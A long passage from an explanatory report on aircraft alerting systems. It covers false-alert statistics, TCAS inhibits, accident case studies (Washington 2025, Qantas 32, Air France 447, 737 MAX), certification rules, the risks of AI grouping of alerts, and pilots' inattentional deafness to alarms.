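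The likely reason is that the levels carried little information. In the first experiment, the on-off alert was right 78% of the time and the top level of the graded alert 81% of the time. In the second, the figures were 72% and 71%. The middle level was right about half the time, so pilots had to check the traffic anyway. The result is stronger evidence against this design than against graded alerts in general. A useful top level would have to be right much more often than the alert it replaces, and designers can check its accuracy on recorded data before testing the alert with pilots.

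### Combining alerts and planning around the crew

Another remedy is to compare the outputs of several systems before alerting the crew. Suppose a leak has a prior probability of 0.0001, and two detectors each have a hit rate of 0.99 and a false alert rate of 0.01, with independent errors. An alert from one detector, considered alone, means the chance of a leak is about 1%, while alerts from both raise it to about 50%. Waiting for both would still catch 98% of leaks. The gain disappears if both detectors rely on the same faulty gauge.

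*ALARMS* (Carlin, Schurr and Marecki, 2012) describes a NASA project that used this idea on a larger scale. The team identified 60 aircraft subsystems and 20 hazards, and recorded which subsystems can alert for which hazards. They built these links into a Bayesian network, which infers the probable hazards from the alerts. For example, the vertical navigation system and the traffic display can both give alerts related to an altitude deviation. If both do, the network treats the deviation as more certain and more urgent.

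A second part of ALARMS, the planner, decides what to do about the hazards. It uses a time-dependent Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when nobody knows exactly how long each will take. The calculation has four main ingredients:

1. The state is the current alert level of every hazard.
2. For each hazard, the planner can give the pilot full information and leave the response to them, automate some or all of the response, or do nothing.
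3. Each action has a range of possible durations. Pilots take longer than automation, and longer still in busy phases of flight.
4. The planner earns a reward for each hazard resolved before a deadline, and a larger one if the pilot resolves it.

The planner then picks the action with the highest expected reward for the time remaining. In one example, where the only hazard is bad weather at the advisory level, the planner assigns it to the pilot if more than five seconds remain. Otherwise it chooses more automation, because the pilot probably wouldn't finish in time. When there is also a less serious altitude deviation, the planner assigns both hazards to the pilot at first, then hands the altitude deviation to the automation as the deadline approaches. It makes this switch earlier during landing.

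This approach accounts for whether the crew can still use an alert, which a fixed threshold does not. But its decisions depend on the rewards and response times that the designer enters. Carlin and colleagues assumed that every action eventually resolves its hazard, and used only the phase of flight to represent the pilot's condition. If the model overestimates how busy a pilot is, it could take over a task that the pilot was about to do, or withhold information that the pilot needed. The planner also took 40.5 seconds to solve an example with two hazards, so the team expected to calculate the plans beforehand and have the aircraft look them up.

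### Timing and inhibits in TCAS

An alert must also come at the right time. Jones describes the trade-off for cars in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. An earlier warning leaves more time to respond, but it is more likely to be unnecessary because the hazard may go away by itself. Auto-GCAS handles the same problem with its nuisance budget.

Airliners use the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, TCAS II, to avoid hitting other aircraft. It sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate their distance, direction and height. It then alerts the crew in two stages.

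TCAS first issues a traffic advisory. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow on the display. Pilots should look for the aircraft, but they are not allowed to manoeuvre on this alert alone. If the threat grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend". If both aircraft have TCAS II, their systems coordinate the advisories so that they don't both climb. Pilots should respond within five seconds, even if a controller has told them to do something else.

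TCAS can issue its first alert early because it takes a few seconds of the crew's attention. The second alert disrupts the flight, so TCAS issues it later, when a collision is more likely.

TCAS also inhibits alerts in conditions where they would distract or mislead. It gives no resolution advisories below about 900 feet above the ground in a descent or 1,100 feet in a climb. In a descent below 400 feet, it silences the voice for traffic advisories but keeps the yellow text on the display.

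The NTSB explains that the limits date from a time when TCAS could not reliably detect whether an aircraft was on the ground. Aircraft waiting to take off would trigger resolution advisories for crews landing over them. Modern transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, which reduces this problem, but the limits stayed the same.

### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on board died. The jet's traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) worked as designed, but the NTSB found it ineffective because of its activation criteria and the rules that inhibit its alerts at low altitude.

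The jet was at about 450 feet when the crew heard "Traffic, traffic", 19 seconds before the collision. According to FAA guidance, pilots need about 12.5 seconds to spot an aircraft, recognise the danger and avoid it, so in theory the crew had enough time. But the captain was turning to line up with the runway, while the first officer was checking the approach and probably watching another aircraft take off. The advisory didn't give the helicopter's direction, so the pilots would have had to find it on a display and then look for it outside, where its lights blended into those of the city.

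Because the jet was below 900 feet, no resolution advisory followed. The crew may have taken this to mean that the danger was not serious. Investigators asked five PSA pilots for the height below which the advisories stop, and only one knew it (Bramble, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). The display showed "TA ONLY", but two busy pilots could easily overlook it.

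The investigators had two other PSA crews fly the same approach in a simulator, with a traffic advisory at about the same point, and asked the pilots to look for the traffic for five seconds. One captain found that the aircraft had become too high on the approach and decided to go around. Both pilots in that crew rated their workload at 7 out of 10, which means intolerable on that scale. Two crews are too few to show how often an advisory would disrupt an approach, but the test shows that even a search of a few seconds can disrupt one.

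The NTSB also simulated what other equipment would have done. Some of it uses ADS-B In, which receives the positions and speeds that other aircraft broadcast.

| Seconds before the collision | Alert | Why the crew did not get it |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Jet: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" | No approved ADS-B In equipment for this type of jet |
| 48 | Helicopter: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, 2 miles, 500 ft above" | The pilots' tablets could not send sound to their helmets |
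| 35 | Jet: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, two miles" | No approved ADS-B In equipment for this type of jet |
| About 27 | Jet: traffic advisory from ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS | Not yet in service |
| 19 | Jet: "Traffic, traffic" | The crew received this alert |

The earlier alerts would have shown the jet's crew where to look while they were less busy. The NTSB recommended that traffic advisories include the other aircraft's direction, height and distance, and that displays show which way it is heading. These changes are low-risk because they make each alert more useful without increasing the number of alerts.

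Whether to alert crews a minute ahead is harder to judge. Near this airport, aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month, and almost all of these encounters ended harmlessly. If crews had heard an alert for many of them, they might have learned to ignore the alerts.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested lower inhibit altitudes by simulating the encounter with variations in the position data. It measured the risk of a near midair collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. When TCAS could give resolution advisories down to 300 feet, the risk fell by more than 65%. With ACAS Xa and the same lower limit, it fell by more than 90%. Unless the limit was lowered, ACAS Xa would not have given a resolution advisory either.

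These results are strong evidence that an instruction to climb or descend would have helped this crew if they had followed it within five seconds, as the simulation assumed. The laboratory replayed an encounter that had ended in a collision, so it could measure how often the changed system would succeed, but not how many needless climbs it would trigger close to the ground on other flights. The success rate is only one axis of Kuchar's curve. The NTSB allowed for this by asking the FAA to study whether lower limits are feasible before requiring them.

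Better alerts would have been a last defence. The helicopter route left as little as 75 feet between helicopters and aircraft approaching that runway, and controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid them. The controllers' own conflict alert had sounded in the background of 18 transmissions in the previous half hour. When it sounded for these two aircraft, the controller took about six seconds to respond, partly because he was talking to another helicopter.

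### What learned detectors change

The NTSB describes ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xa, as using probabilistic models based on machine learning. FAA studies found that ACAS Xa improves safety by 20% compared with TCAS while giving 65% fewer alerts. A new alert threshold alone could not have improved both figures, so ACAS Xa must be better at distinguishing hazards from safe encounters. Part of the gain may come from its additional ADS-B data rather than the learned models.

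With a learned detector, developers can also choose the threshold from data instead of an engineer's judgement. Tech Briefs describes software that uses a model fitted to recorded data to design the alarm with the fewest false alarms for a given detection probability. The software assumes the system is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, but that assumption fails when an aircraft flies from clear air into icing.

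Suppose the developers of the invented leak detector choose the threshold in the fourth row, where 45% of alerts are right. If turbulence makes the fuel readings noisier and raises the false alert rate from 0.0001 to 0.001, only about 8% of alerts will be right at the same threshold.

The training data can cause a similar error before the first flight. Leaks are rare, so developers may train a model on equal numbers of flights with and without leaks. A model that is well calibrated on those examples might give a 0.99 probability of a leak for some set of readings. In service, where only one flight in 10,000 has a leak, the probability for the same readings would be about 0.01. If the developers put 0.99 into the cost rule without correcting it, the system would give far more false alerts than they expected.

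Developers should therefore measure misses and false alerts separately for each condition, such as turbulence, icing and each engine type, using a realistic proportion of hazards. Airlines would have to keep counting both after the system enters service. Misses are much harder to count than false alerts, which happen often. A detector with a hit rate of 0.99 would miss only one leak per million flights, so an airline might fly for years before it found out that the true rate was worse.

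## Ranking alerts and coping with many at once

A burst engine can set off dozens of alerts within seconds, and all of them may be correct. Two pilots can deal with only one or two problems at a time, so the alerting system has to rank the alerts, hold some back and direct the crew to the right procedure.

### The certification rule

Airliners certified in the United States must meet regulation 14 CFR 25.1322, and EASA's counterpart is CS 25.1322. The first US version took effect in 1977 and prescribed separate coloured lights. The FAA replaced it in 2010 because newer systems, which combine text, sound and vibration, are better at alerting crews and helping them decide what to do.

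The current rule, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), has three levels of alert. The FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), is not mandatory, but the agency still lists it as active. It adds a special kind of warning for dangers such as windshear or rising terrain, where a pilot has no time to look up what a general alarm means.

| Alert | Crew response | Colour | How it gets attention |
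|---|---|---|---|
| Time-critical warning | Act at once, without consulting other displays | Red | Its own voice or tone, and a message in front of each pilot |
| Warning | Be aware and act immediately | Red | At least two senses |
| Caution | Be aware immediately, act soon | Amber or yellow | At least two senses |
| Advisory | Be aware, perhaps act later | Any except red or green | Usually sight only |

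Manufacturers may use red and amber only sparingly for anything other than alerts, so that crews don't become used to these colors. Weather radar and terrain displays are among the accepted exceptions.

Only one alert should sound at a time. A sound normally finishes before the next one starts, but a more urgent alert must interrupt it if waiting would delay the crew's response. On the screen, pilots must be able to tell which message in each level is the newest or the most urgent.

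The guidance calls for inhibiting an alert when it could cause a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting a response, when the crew don't need the information, or when one message can replace several. The FAA calls this replacement a collector message. For example, losing two hydraulic systems requires a different procedure from losing one. The alerting logic therefore shows one message for the double failure and inhibits the two single-failure messages, which would lead the crew to the wrong checklist.

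Pilots must be able to acknowledge and silence each warning or caution, unless the alert has to be continuous. They also need a way to stop the sound or light of a faulty alert that interferes with flying. That control must not be so easy to reach that a pilot could operate it by reflex, and the cockpit must show clearly that the alert is off. Under the guidance, pulling a circuit breaker is not acceptable as the main way to stop a faulty alert.

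### From a hot turbine to a checklist

On an Airbus A380, an overheating turbine leads to a checklist in seven steps. Most of the details come from an accident report by Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB.

1. Sensors measure the temperature in the engine, and the engine's controller passes the readings on to the flight warning computers.
2. If a reading is beyond its limit, the computers generate an alert at one of three levels.
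3. The computers check the phase of flight. The A380 has 12 phases, and ECAM inhibits many alerts during take-off and the initial climb.
4. If there are several alerts, the computers put the most important procedure first.
5. A light and a sound attract the crew's attention, and the procedure appears on a central display.
6. The pilot monitoring reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it as done. For an overheating turbine, this means moving the thrust lever to idle and watching the engine for 30 seconds.
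7. Once the crew have finished every procedure, a status page lists the systems that no longer work, the resulting limits on the flight, and any steps left for the descent or approach.

ECAM shows both its middle and its lowest level in amber, but alerts at the lowest level make no sound.

Boeing's EICAS leaves more of the ordering to the crew, who decide which checklist to do first. It lists warnings first, then cautions, then advisories, with the newest message at the top of each group. Pilots can clear cautions and advisories from the screen and recall them later, but warnings stay until the condition ends.

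ECAM ranks the procedures as well as the faults. If a more urgent fault appears, its procedure replaces the one the crew are working through. This saves the crew a decision when they are busy, but engineers set the order of priority before the flight.

### Qantas Flight 32: about 100 faults in an hour

On 4 November 2010, four minutes after a Qantas A380 took off from Singapore with 469 people on board, a turbine disc burst in one of its left engines. The turbine overheat message had appeared three seconds earlier. Fragments of the disc cut about 650 wires and damaged the hydraulic, electrical, fuel, braking and flight-control systems. Within an hour, ECAM had identified about 100 significant faults and checklists, according to *After Shock*, Darby's (2012) review of the captain's book about the flight.

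The list was unstable at first. Nearly all the alerts reset 22 seconds after the first message and reappeared 27 seconds later. While the crew were watching the overheated engine, a fire warning replaced the overheat procedure for about two seconds. The overheat procedure then returned and restarted its 30-second wait.

About nine minutes after the first message, the crew saw that one of the upcoming procedures concerned the yellow hydraulic system. The two right engines power that system, but the damage was on the left, so the pilots wondered whether ECAM was faulty. They opened the engine and hydraulic pages, discussed what they saw, and decided to follow the messages. Airbus later told the ATSB that every message had matched an actual condition of the aircraft.

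Some messages were correct but useless. An advisory about low oil in the failed engine kept coming back after the crew had shut that engine down. One fuel procedure included a step to reset the fuel computer, which brought back procedures the crew had already completed.

The fuel procedures also depended on the tanks being intact. The second officer had gone into the cabin and seen fuel pouring from the left wing, so the crew decided not to transfer any more fuel. Another ECAM procedure, for low fuel, would have moved fuel forward from the tail, and the ATSB calculated that about half of it would have gone into a leaking tank.

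According to the ATSB, the crew needed about 50 minutes to complete all the initial procedures. In its reconstruction, they reached the end of the message list after 36 minutes. They had three extra pilots in the cockpit, plenty of fuel, good weather and a working autopilot, which few crews could count on.

The alerts also masked a call from the cabin. Cabin crew tried to report the damage with the emergency call button, which sounds a horn in the cockpit. The pilots mistook the horn for another ECAM alert and cancelled it.

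The phase-of-flight logic also inhibited the message for a real fault, a loss of brake pressure on the left wing's landing gear, but the crew knew from other messages that braking was reduced.

The landing-distance software had a similar weakness to the message list, because it treated each failure separately. When the crew entered nine failed systems and the maximum landing weight, the software added a safety margin for each failure and gave no result. The crew then entered the actual weight, which was higher. The software applied the margin only once for weights above the maximum, so it calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare. The aircraft landed safely and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

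The captain wrote that he couldn't work out how all the failures affected one another. Darby reports that the turning point came when he decided to concentrate on what still worked. ECAM's messages were about what had failed, so the crew had to use the system pages to determine for themselves what was still working. The captain's website, QF32 (2015), lists changes he suggested to Airbus, including a "LAND ASAP" button on the ECAM control panel.

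### Air France Flight 447: a warning that stopped in a stall

Ranking alerts relies on each alert staying on for as long as the danger lasts. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05, while the captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls.

According to the 2012 final report by the French investigation bureau, the BEA, the pilot flying then raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning began at 02:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it.

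The warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The warning depends on vanes that measure the angle of attack, which is the angle at which air meets the aircraft. When all the measured airspeeds fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the vane readings as invalid and switched the warning off. This logic makes sense on the ground, where too little air flows past the vanes to align them. In this stall, the probes measured very little airspeed because the nose was so high.

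When the pilot lowered the nose, the right response to a stall, the measured speed rose and the warning came back. Raising the nose could make it stop. A crew who judged their actions by the warning would have reached the wrong conclusion. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, and all 228 people on board died.

The crew had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of correct warning, so the misleading silence can't be the whole explanation. The BEA also criticised the other messages. ECAM listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of some flight-control protections, but the crew got no message that the airspeed was unreliable. They could not see how the messages were connected. The BEA recommended that EASA review how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds, and study whether crews should get a dedicated alert when the monitoring detects this kind of problem.

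### The 737 MAX: no alert for the most urgent problem

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The accidents killed 346 people. In both, the left angle-of-attack sensor read far too high.

That one sensor fed several systems. It triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the captain's control column to warn of a stall. The computers also use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude, so the left and right displays showed different values for both, and a message appeared for each disagreement.

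The same reading activated MCAS, flight-control software that lowers the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS had no alert of its own, so the pilots could see the trim wheels turning beside their knees and feel the control column getting heavier, but they got no message identifying which system was moving the stabiliser or why. The MAX was supposed to have an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, but because of a mistake in Boeing's software, it worked only with an optional display, which the Lion Air aircraft didn't have.

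On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker ran for almost the entire flight, and the first officer searched for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the trim switch before handing over control. The aircraft crashed about 11 minutes after take-off. A different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft the previous day. They cut power to the stabiliser motor and completed the flight with help from a third pilot in the cockpit.

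On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. This crew did cut the power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying fast and they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand against the air loads. They restored the power, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

Better ranking of the existing messages would not have been enough, because the crews first had to stop the stabiliser from moving and none of the messages was about the stabiliser. The 737 also has no central list like EICAS. Its alerts are spread over lights, display messages and the shaking column, and the FAA had let Boeing keep this older arrangement in the MAX without fully meeting the 2010 rule.

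### Recommendations, law and the two remaining variants

In September 2019, the NTSB issued seven recommendations about the assumptions behind such designs. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and correct it promptly. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the failed sensor, so the test pilots did not have to deal with the stick shaker or disagreement messages.

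The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX, accounting for every alert that a failure could produce, and to have the same done for other airliners. It also asked for better methods of checking manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots will respond. Finally, it recommended design standards for diagnostic tools that would make failure indications clearer and rank them better. AI grouping is meant to do this, though the NTSB did not specify AI.

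Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and acts only once per event. Congress went further in December 2020 and passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Starting two years later, the FAA could certify a new airliner only if its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew prioritise their actions.

Two versions of the MAX, the small 737-7 and the large 737-10, were still uncertified as the deadline approached. Boeing asked for an exemption, arguing that pilots who move between versions of the 737 are safer if the alerting is the same in all of them. Relatives of the victims opposed the exemption, as did the Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines pilots and wanted a modern alerting system to reduce confusion during complex failures. Consistent alerting is a real benefit, but the same argument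 could justify keeping the old design in every future 737.

In December 2022, Congress lifted the deadline for both versions on two conditions. Boeing must add a calculated angle of attack, as a third value to compare with the readings from the two sensors, and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. New MAX aircraft must have both features starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, and all MAX aircraft in service must have them starting three years after certification. The changes would help with the failure that caused the two accidents, but they do not give the 737 a ranked central list of alerts.

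At the start of 2026, the FAA had not yet certified either version, and Boeing expected both approvals during the year. In February, the alerting rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR 25.1322* (2010), still had the wording adopted after the 1977 rule.

### One failure shown in three ways

Suppose the left angle-of-attack sensor on a fictional airliner jams at a high reading during the climb and triggers six messages. The table shows the messages in order of arrival, as a ranked list with inhibits, and as an AI system might group them.

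| Flat list | Ranked list with inhibits | Grouped by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| AIRSPEED DISAGREE | STALL (red) | STALL (red) |
| WINDSHEAR DETECTION FAULT | AUTOPILOT OFF (red) | AUTOPILOT OFF (red) |
| ALTITUDE DISAGREE | AIRSPEED DISAGREE (amber) | Probable cause: left angle-of-attack sensor |
| STALL | ALTITUDE DISAGREE (amber) | Right sensor reads normal |
| RUDDER LIMIT FAULT | Two messages held for later | Open checklist: unreliable airspeed |
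| AUTOPILOT OFF | | Show all six messages |

The flat list puts the most urgent message fourth. The ranked list puts it first and holds back two faults that need no action yet, but the crew still see what look like several separate problems and might start a checklist for each. The grouped version presents them as one problem with one checklist. It also gives the crew a reason to compare the two sensors, which could help them judge whether the stall warning is real.

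Grouping works because unrelated faults rarely happen together. If each of the six faults occurred independently on one flight in 10,000, all six would coincide on one flight in 10²⁴. A single sensor that jams on one flight in 100,000 is a far more likely cause of all six.

Finding the right common cause is harder. Suppose ice sometimes disturbs the sensors while the aircraft really is close to a stall, and this also produces all six messages. If it happens on one flight in a million, the jammed sensor is ten times as likely. The AI would be right to name the sensor in about 91% of such cases:

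0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.000001) = 0.91

In the other 9%, the crew would see a plausible reason to dismiss a genuine stall warning. They might then hold the nose up, as the pilots of Air France 447 did. Showing the wrong cause can therefore be worse than showing a flat list, which is confusing but doesn't give the crew a reason to ignore the most important line.

Grouping messages under the wrong cause can also hide the evidence against that cause. If a seventh message reported that the heater on the right sensor had failed, a pilot might suspect ice. An AI that grouped this message under the left sensor would hide that clue. The display should therefore separately list, next to the group, any message that the proposed cause doesn't explain.

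For these reasons, the raw messages must stay available. A pilot should be able to bring up the full ranked list with one press, and conventional logic should produce that list independently so that it remains available if the AI fails. Warnings such as STALL should never be hidden in a group. The readings of both sensors should be available too, because the messages can be based on bad data. On Qantas 32, the A380's electrical monitoring registered a contactor (a heavy-duty switch) as closed when its contacts had opened.

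A conventional collector message is allowed to hide other messages because engineers have worked out in advance exactly which failures it stands for. An AI estimates the probable cause during the flight, so its message shouldn't be allowed to hide others in the same way. The FAA's guidance also calls for special care to avoid alerts that could increase the danger if a crew misread them, such as a fire warning for one engine that pilots could mistake for a fire in another.

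### How little AI grouping has been tested

As early as the late 1980s, NASA researchers built Faultfinder, an expert system that diagnosed aircraft faults from their symptoms. But research on cockpit alerts has produced far more designs than experiments with pilots.

ALARMS, the NASA project that plans alerts around the crew's available time, is one of the more detailed designs. Its Bayesian network uses a rule called noisy-OR to link hazards to alerts. Each hazard that is present has its own chance p of triggering a given alert, and the alert stays silent only if every hazard fails to trigger it:

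P(alert) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

For example, if icing alone triggers an alert with probability 0.9 and bad weather alone triggers it with probability 0.5, the two together trigger it with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Once the network has estimated the hazards, a threshold picks the highest alert level for which there is evidence. This level sets the time available, from less than 10 seconds for the most urgent hazards to less than 40 seconds for a caution.

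The noisy-OR rule keeps the network manageable, because designers can estimate each link separately instead of every combination of hazards. But the network can identify only hazards that its designers included. Qantas 32 would have been hard to diagnose, since the damage exceeded that predicted in regulators' guidance on engine bursts.

In a computer demonstration, Carlin and colleagues applied the system to two hazards and only four alert sources (weather radar, ice protection, vertical navigation and the traffic display). It estimated the hazards in less than a second. The calculation therefore works on a small problem, but no pilots took part, so the demonstration does not show whether crews would understand the result or notice a wrong one.

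The planner's option of doing nothing about a hazard, without telling the pilot, also fits poorly with the certification rule, 25.1322, which requires the crew to become aware of a warning or caution immediately. A manufacturer would have to show that each omitted alert met the conditions for an inhibit, which is difficult if software decides during the flight which alerts to omit.

Other work adjusts alerts to how well the person is coping. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework for people who supervise several emergency-response drones. If an operator's responses slow down, the system could change the type and frequency of its alerts. The paper illustrates this design with drone examples and doesn't test it in a cockpit. A pilot who responds slowly might be overloaded, or might rightly be dealing with something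 more important.

A language model could turn a list of messages into a short summary, but it could also omit a message or connect two unrelated ones. Showing the original messages beside the summary, as ClearNOTAMs does with notices, would reduce this risk. However, pilots usually read notices before a flight, when they have time to compare the two.

The most relevant evidence from pilots comes from related problems. Four pilots worked through a single engine checklist with Cranfield's assistant and found the assistant hard to supervise. In the icing experiments, pilots did worse when their aid gave them a wrong diagnosis. None of these experiments tested the grouping of many alerts. To test that, researchers would have to give crews many messages at once, with a wrong cause presented confidently, and record whether the crews open the full list in time.

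## Choosing between sight, sound, touch and speech

Neither pilot will see a message at the top of a ranked list while both are looking out of the window for the runway. Warnings and cautions avoid this problem by using at least two senses. Designers also have to choose a channel for each of the many smaller things a digital assistant will communicate, such as a new radio frequency or a revised landing distance.

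### Why the channel matters

Most drivers find it easier to talk while steering than to read a map while steering. Multiple resource theory explains the difference. As Wickens describes it in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), people have several partly separate supplies of mental capacity, and two tasks interfere most when they need the same ones. The theory divides tasks in four ways:

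- by stage: perceiving and thinking, or choosing and carrying out an action
- by code: spatial or verbal
- by sense: sight or hearing
- by type of vision: focal vision, for reading and recognising things, or ambient vision, for sensing orientation and movement

A simple version of the model turns this into a score. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The designer adds the points for the two tasks, plus one point for each of the four divisions in which the tasks overlap. The total runs from 0 to 8, and a higher total means more interference.

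Suppose an assistant has to give a pilot a radio frequency, which is an easy task. The table applies the model to a pilot who is flying by hand on instruments, a difficult task, and to one who is listening to a controller, an easy task.

| Pilot's other task | Frequency as text | Frequency as speech |
|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand | 3 for difficulty + 3 for overlap (perception, sight, focal vision) = 6 | 3 for difficulty + 1 for overlap (perception) = 4 |
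| Listening to a controller | 2 for difficulty + 2 for overlap (perception, words) = 4 | 2 for difficulty + 3 for overlap (perception, words, hearing) = 5 |

In a two-pilot crew, one pilot usually flies while the other handles the radio. The same message may need a different channel for each, since speech suits the pilot who is flying and text suits the pilot who is on the radio.

The scores can be used to compare designs, but not to judge whether a workload is acceptable. In a driving simulator study, a similar formula accounted for 98% of the variation in how drivers responded to hazards across nine combinations of road and display. It failed to predict how well drivers stayed in their lane, partly because they prioritized it over other tasks. The study tested only these nine conditions, and none involved flying.

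The theory also leaves out auditory preemption, Wickens's term for when a sound pulls people away from a more important task. By the theory's scores alone, speech would seem harmless to a pilot who is busy looking at something. The 2008 model did not yet include touch.

### Comparing the channels

| Channel | Speed of detection | Information carried | Persistence | What can mask it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
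| Text or symbol | Slow unless the pilot is already looking there | A lot, including numbers and maps | Stays on the screen | Clutter, glare, attention elsewhere |
| Tone | Fast, wherever the pilot is looking | One learned meaning per sound | Gone unless it repeats | Other tones, the radio, high workload |
| Speech | Fast to notice, slow to finish | A sentence or two | Gone once spoken | The radio, other voices |
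| Vibration | Fast | One or two simple meanings | Gone unless it repeats | Arm movements, shaking of the aircraft |
| Force on the controls | Fast if the pilot is holding them | How close a limit is, and in which direction | Lasts as long as the condition | Hands off the controls |

Channels that attract attention quickly tend to carry little information, so designers often pair them with more detailed ones. For example, a tone makes the pilot look, and text gives the details. *Effects of Temporal Characteristics on Pilots Perceiving Audiovisual Warning Signals* summarises earlier experiments in which people responded faster and more accurately to combined sight and sound than to either alone.

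Making the sound louder can distract pilots from its meaning. According to *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, many pilots react to a harsh alarm by looking for a way to silence it before they work out what it means. The pilots of Qantas 32 did this with the cabin crew's emergency call, which they mistook for another ECAM alert.

Pilots and engineers often favour displays that let them keep looking outside. For *Enhancing Safety and Workload Management in eVTOL Cockpits*, Alomar and Shafqat (2026) surveyed 50 aviation professionals about future single-pilot electric air taxis and found a strong preference for head-up displays and physical controls when workload is high. A survey can't show that these work better, and Cranfield's pilots misjudged the timing of their own assistant until they tried it.

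### When pilots don't hear an alarm

In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were dealing with a failed landing gear light over the Florida Everglades when their aircraft began to descend. A half-second chime sounded as the aircraft left its assigned altitude, but none of the crew responded. About 100 people died in the crash.

Inattentional deafness is the failure to notice an audible sound while concentrating on something else. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, Frédéric Dehais and colleagues at ISAE-SUPAERO, an aerospace engineering school in Toulouse, had 28 general aviation pilots each make two landings in a simulator. All of them noticed an alarm when it was the only problem. When it sounded while they were dealing with windshear, 11 (39%) did not report it or react appropriately.

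A pilot who doesn't respond to an alarm may not have heard it, or may have heard it and decided that something else, such as windshear, matters more. To distinguish between the two, *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 13 pilots in a motion simulator. The pilots missed 57.7% of the alarms in the difficult scenario. Dehais explains in The Conversation's *Why pilots don't always hear alarms* that the brain's response to missed alarms already differed from its response to heard ones after about a tenth of a second, before a person becomes aware of a sound.

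That makes it unlikely that the pilots were hearing each alarm and choosing not to answer. They may still have stopped listening for alarms earlier because the flying was hard, since attention also affects the early response. Pilots who had favoured sight over hearing in a test beforehand missed more alarms, but working memory did not predict how many alarms a pilot missed.

In another experiment, pilots in a brain scanner flew a simulated aerobatic aircraft and missed about 35% of the alarms. *Neural signature of inattentional deafness* reports that when pilots missed an alarm, the links from a frontal region of the brain to regions that process sound were weaker.

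*Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* (Callan, Gateau and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in real flight. Thirteen pilots and student pilots, with 26 to 350 flight hours, flew a light aircraft for about an hour while an instructor gave them diversions, simulated engine failures and low circuits. Every few seconds they heard a short chirp. One kind of chirp, about 180 of the 900, was the alarm, and the pilots had to press a button when they heard it.

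The pilots missed 38% of the alarms on average, with individual rates from 16% to 65%. They tended to miss alarms when the aircraft was manoeuvring more. Their estimates of how many alarms they had caught were wrong by an average of 13 percentage points, so asking pilots whether they hear their alarms is a poor test.

These percentages probably overstate how often pilots would miss a real warning. Each chirp lasted a tenth of a second and had no consequences for the flight, whereas a cockpit warning often repeats and comes with a light or message. Callan and colleagues also excluded five people, some of whom may have missed too few alarms for the analysis. Still, the experiments show that a sound can be well above the background noise and go unnoticed, so a brief chime is a bad choice for anything the crew must not miss.

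### Making alarms harder to miss

Practice seems to help. Of the 11 pilots who missed the alarm in the windshear, only three had already heard it in the easier landing. The researchers recommend training with realistic cases. But having heard the alarm a few minutes earlier is a large advantage, and the experiment could not show whether it would last until the next flight.

Designers can also use fewer sounds. In *Busy and confused?*, 60 people did a simulated aviation task while listening for a target tone. With no other mental load, they missed 0.5% of the targets when there was one tone and 1.1% when there were two. With three tones they missed 24%, and under high mental load this rose to 69%. An assistant that adds its own chimes could therefore make the existing alarms harder to recognise.

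Another remedy is to change the sound. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) proposes rough alarms, whose loudness fluctuates rapidly, as a scream's does. Since pilots already rush to silence harsh sounds, designers would want to reserve them for a few warnings and check that crews both notice and understand them.

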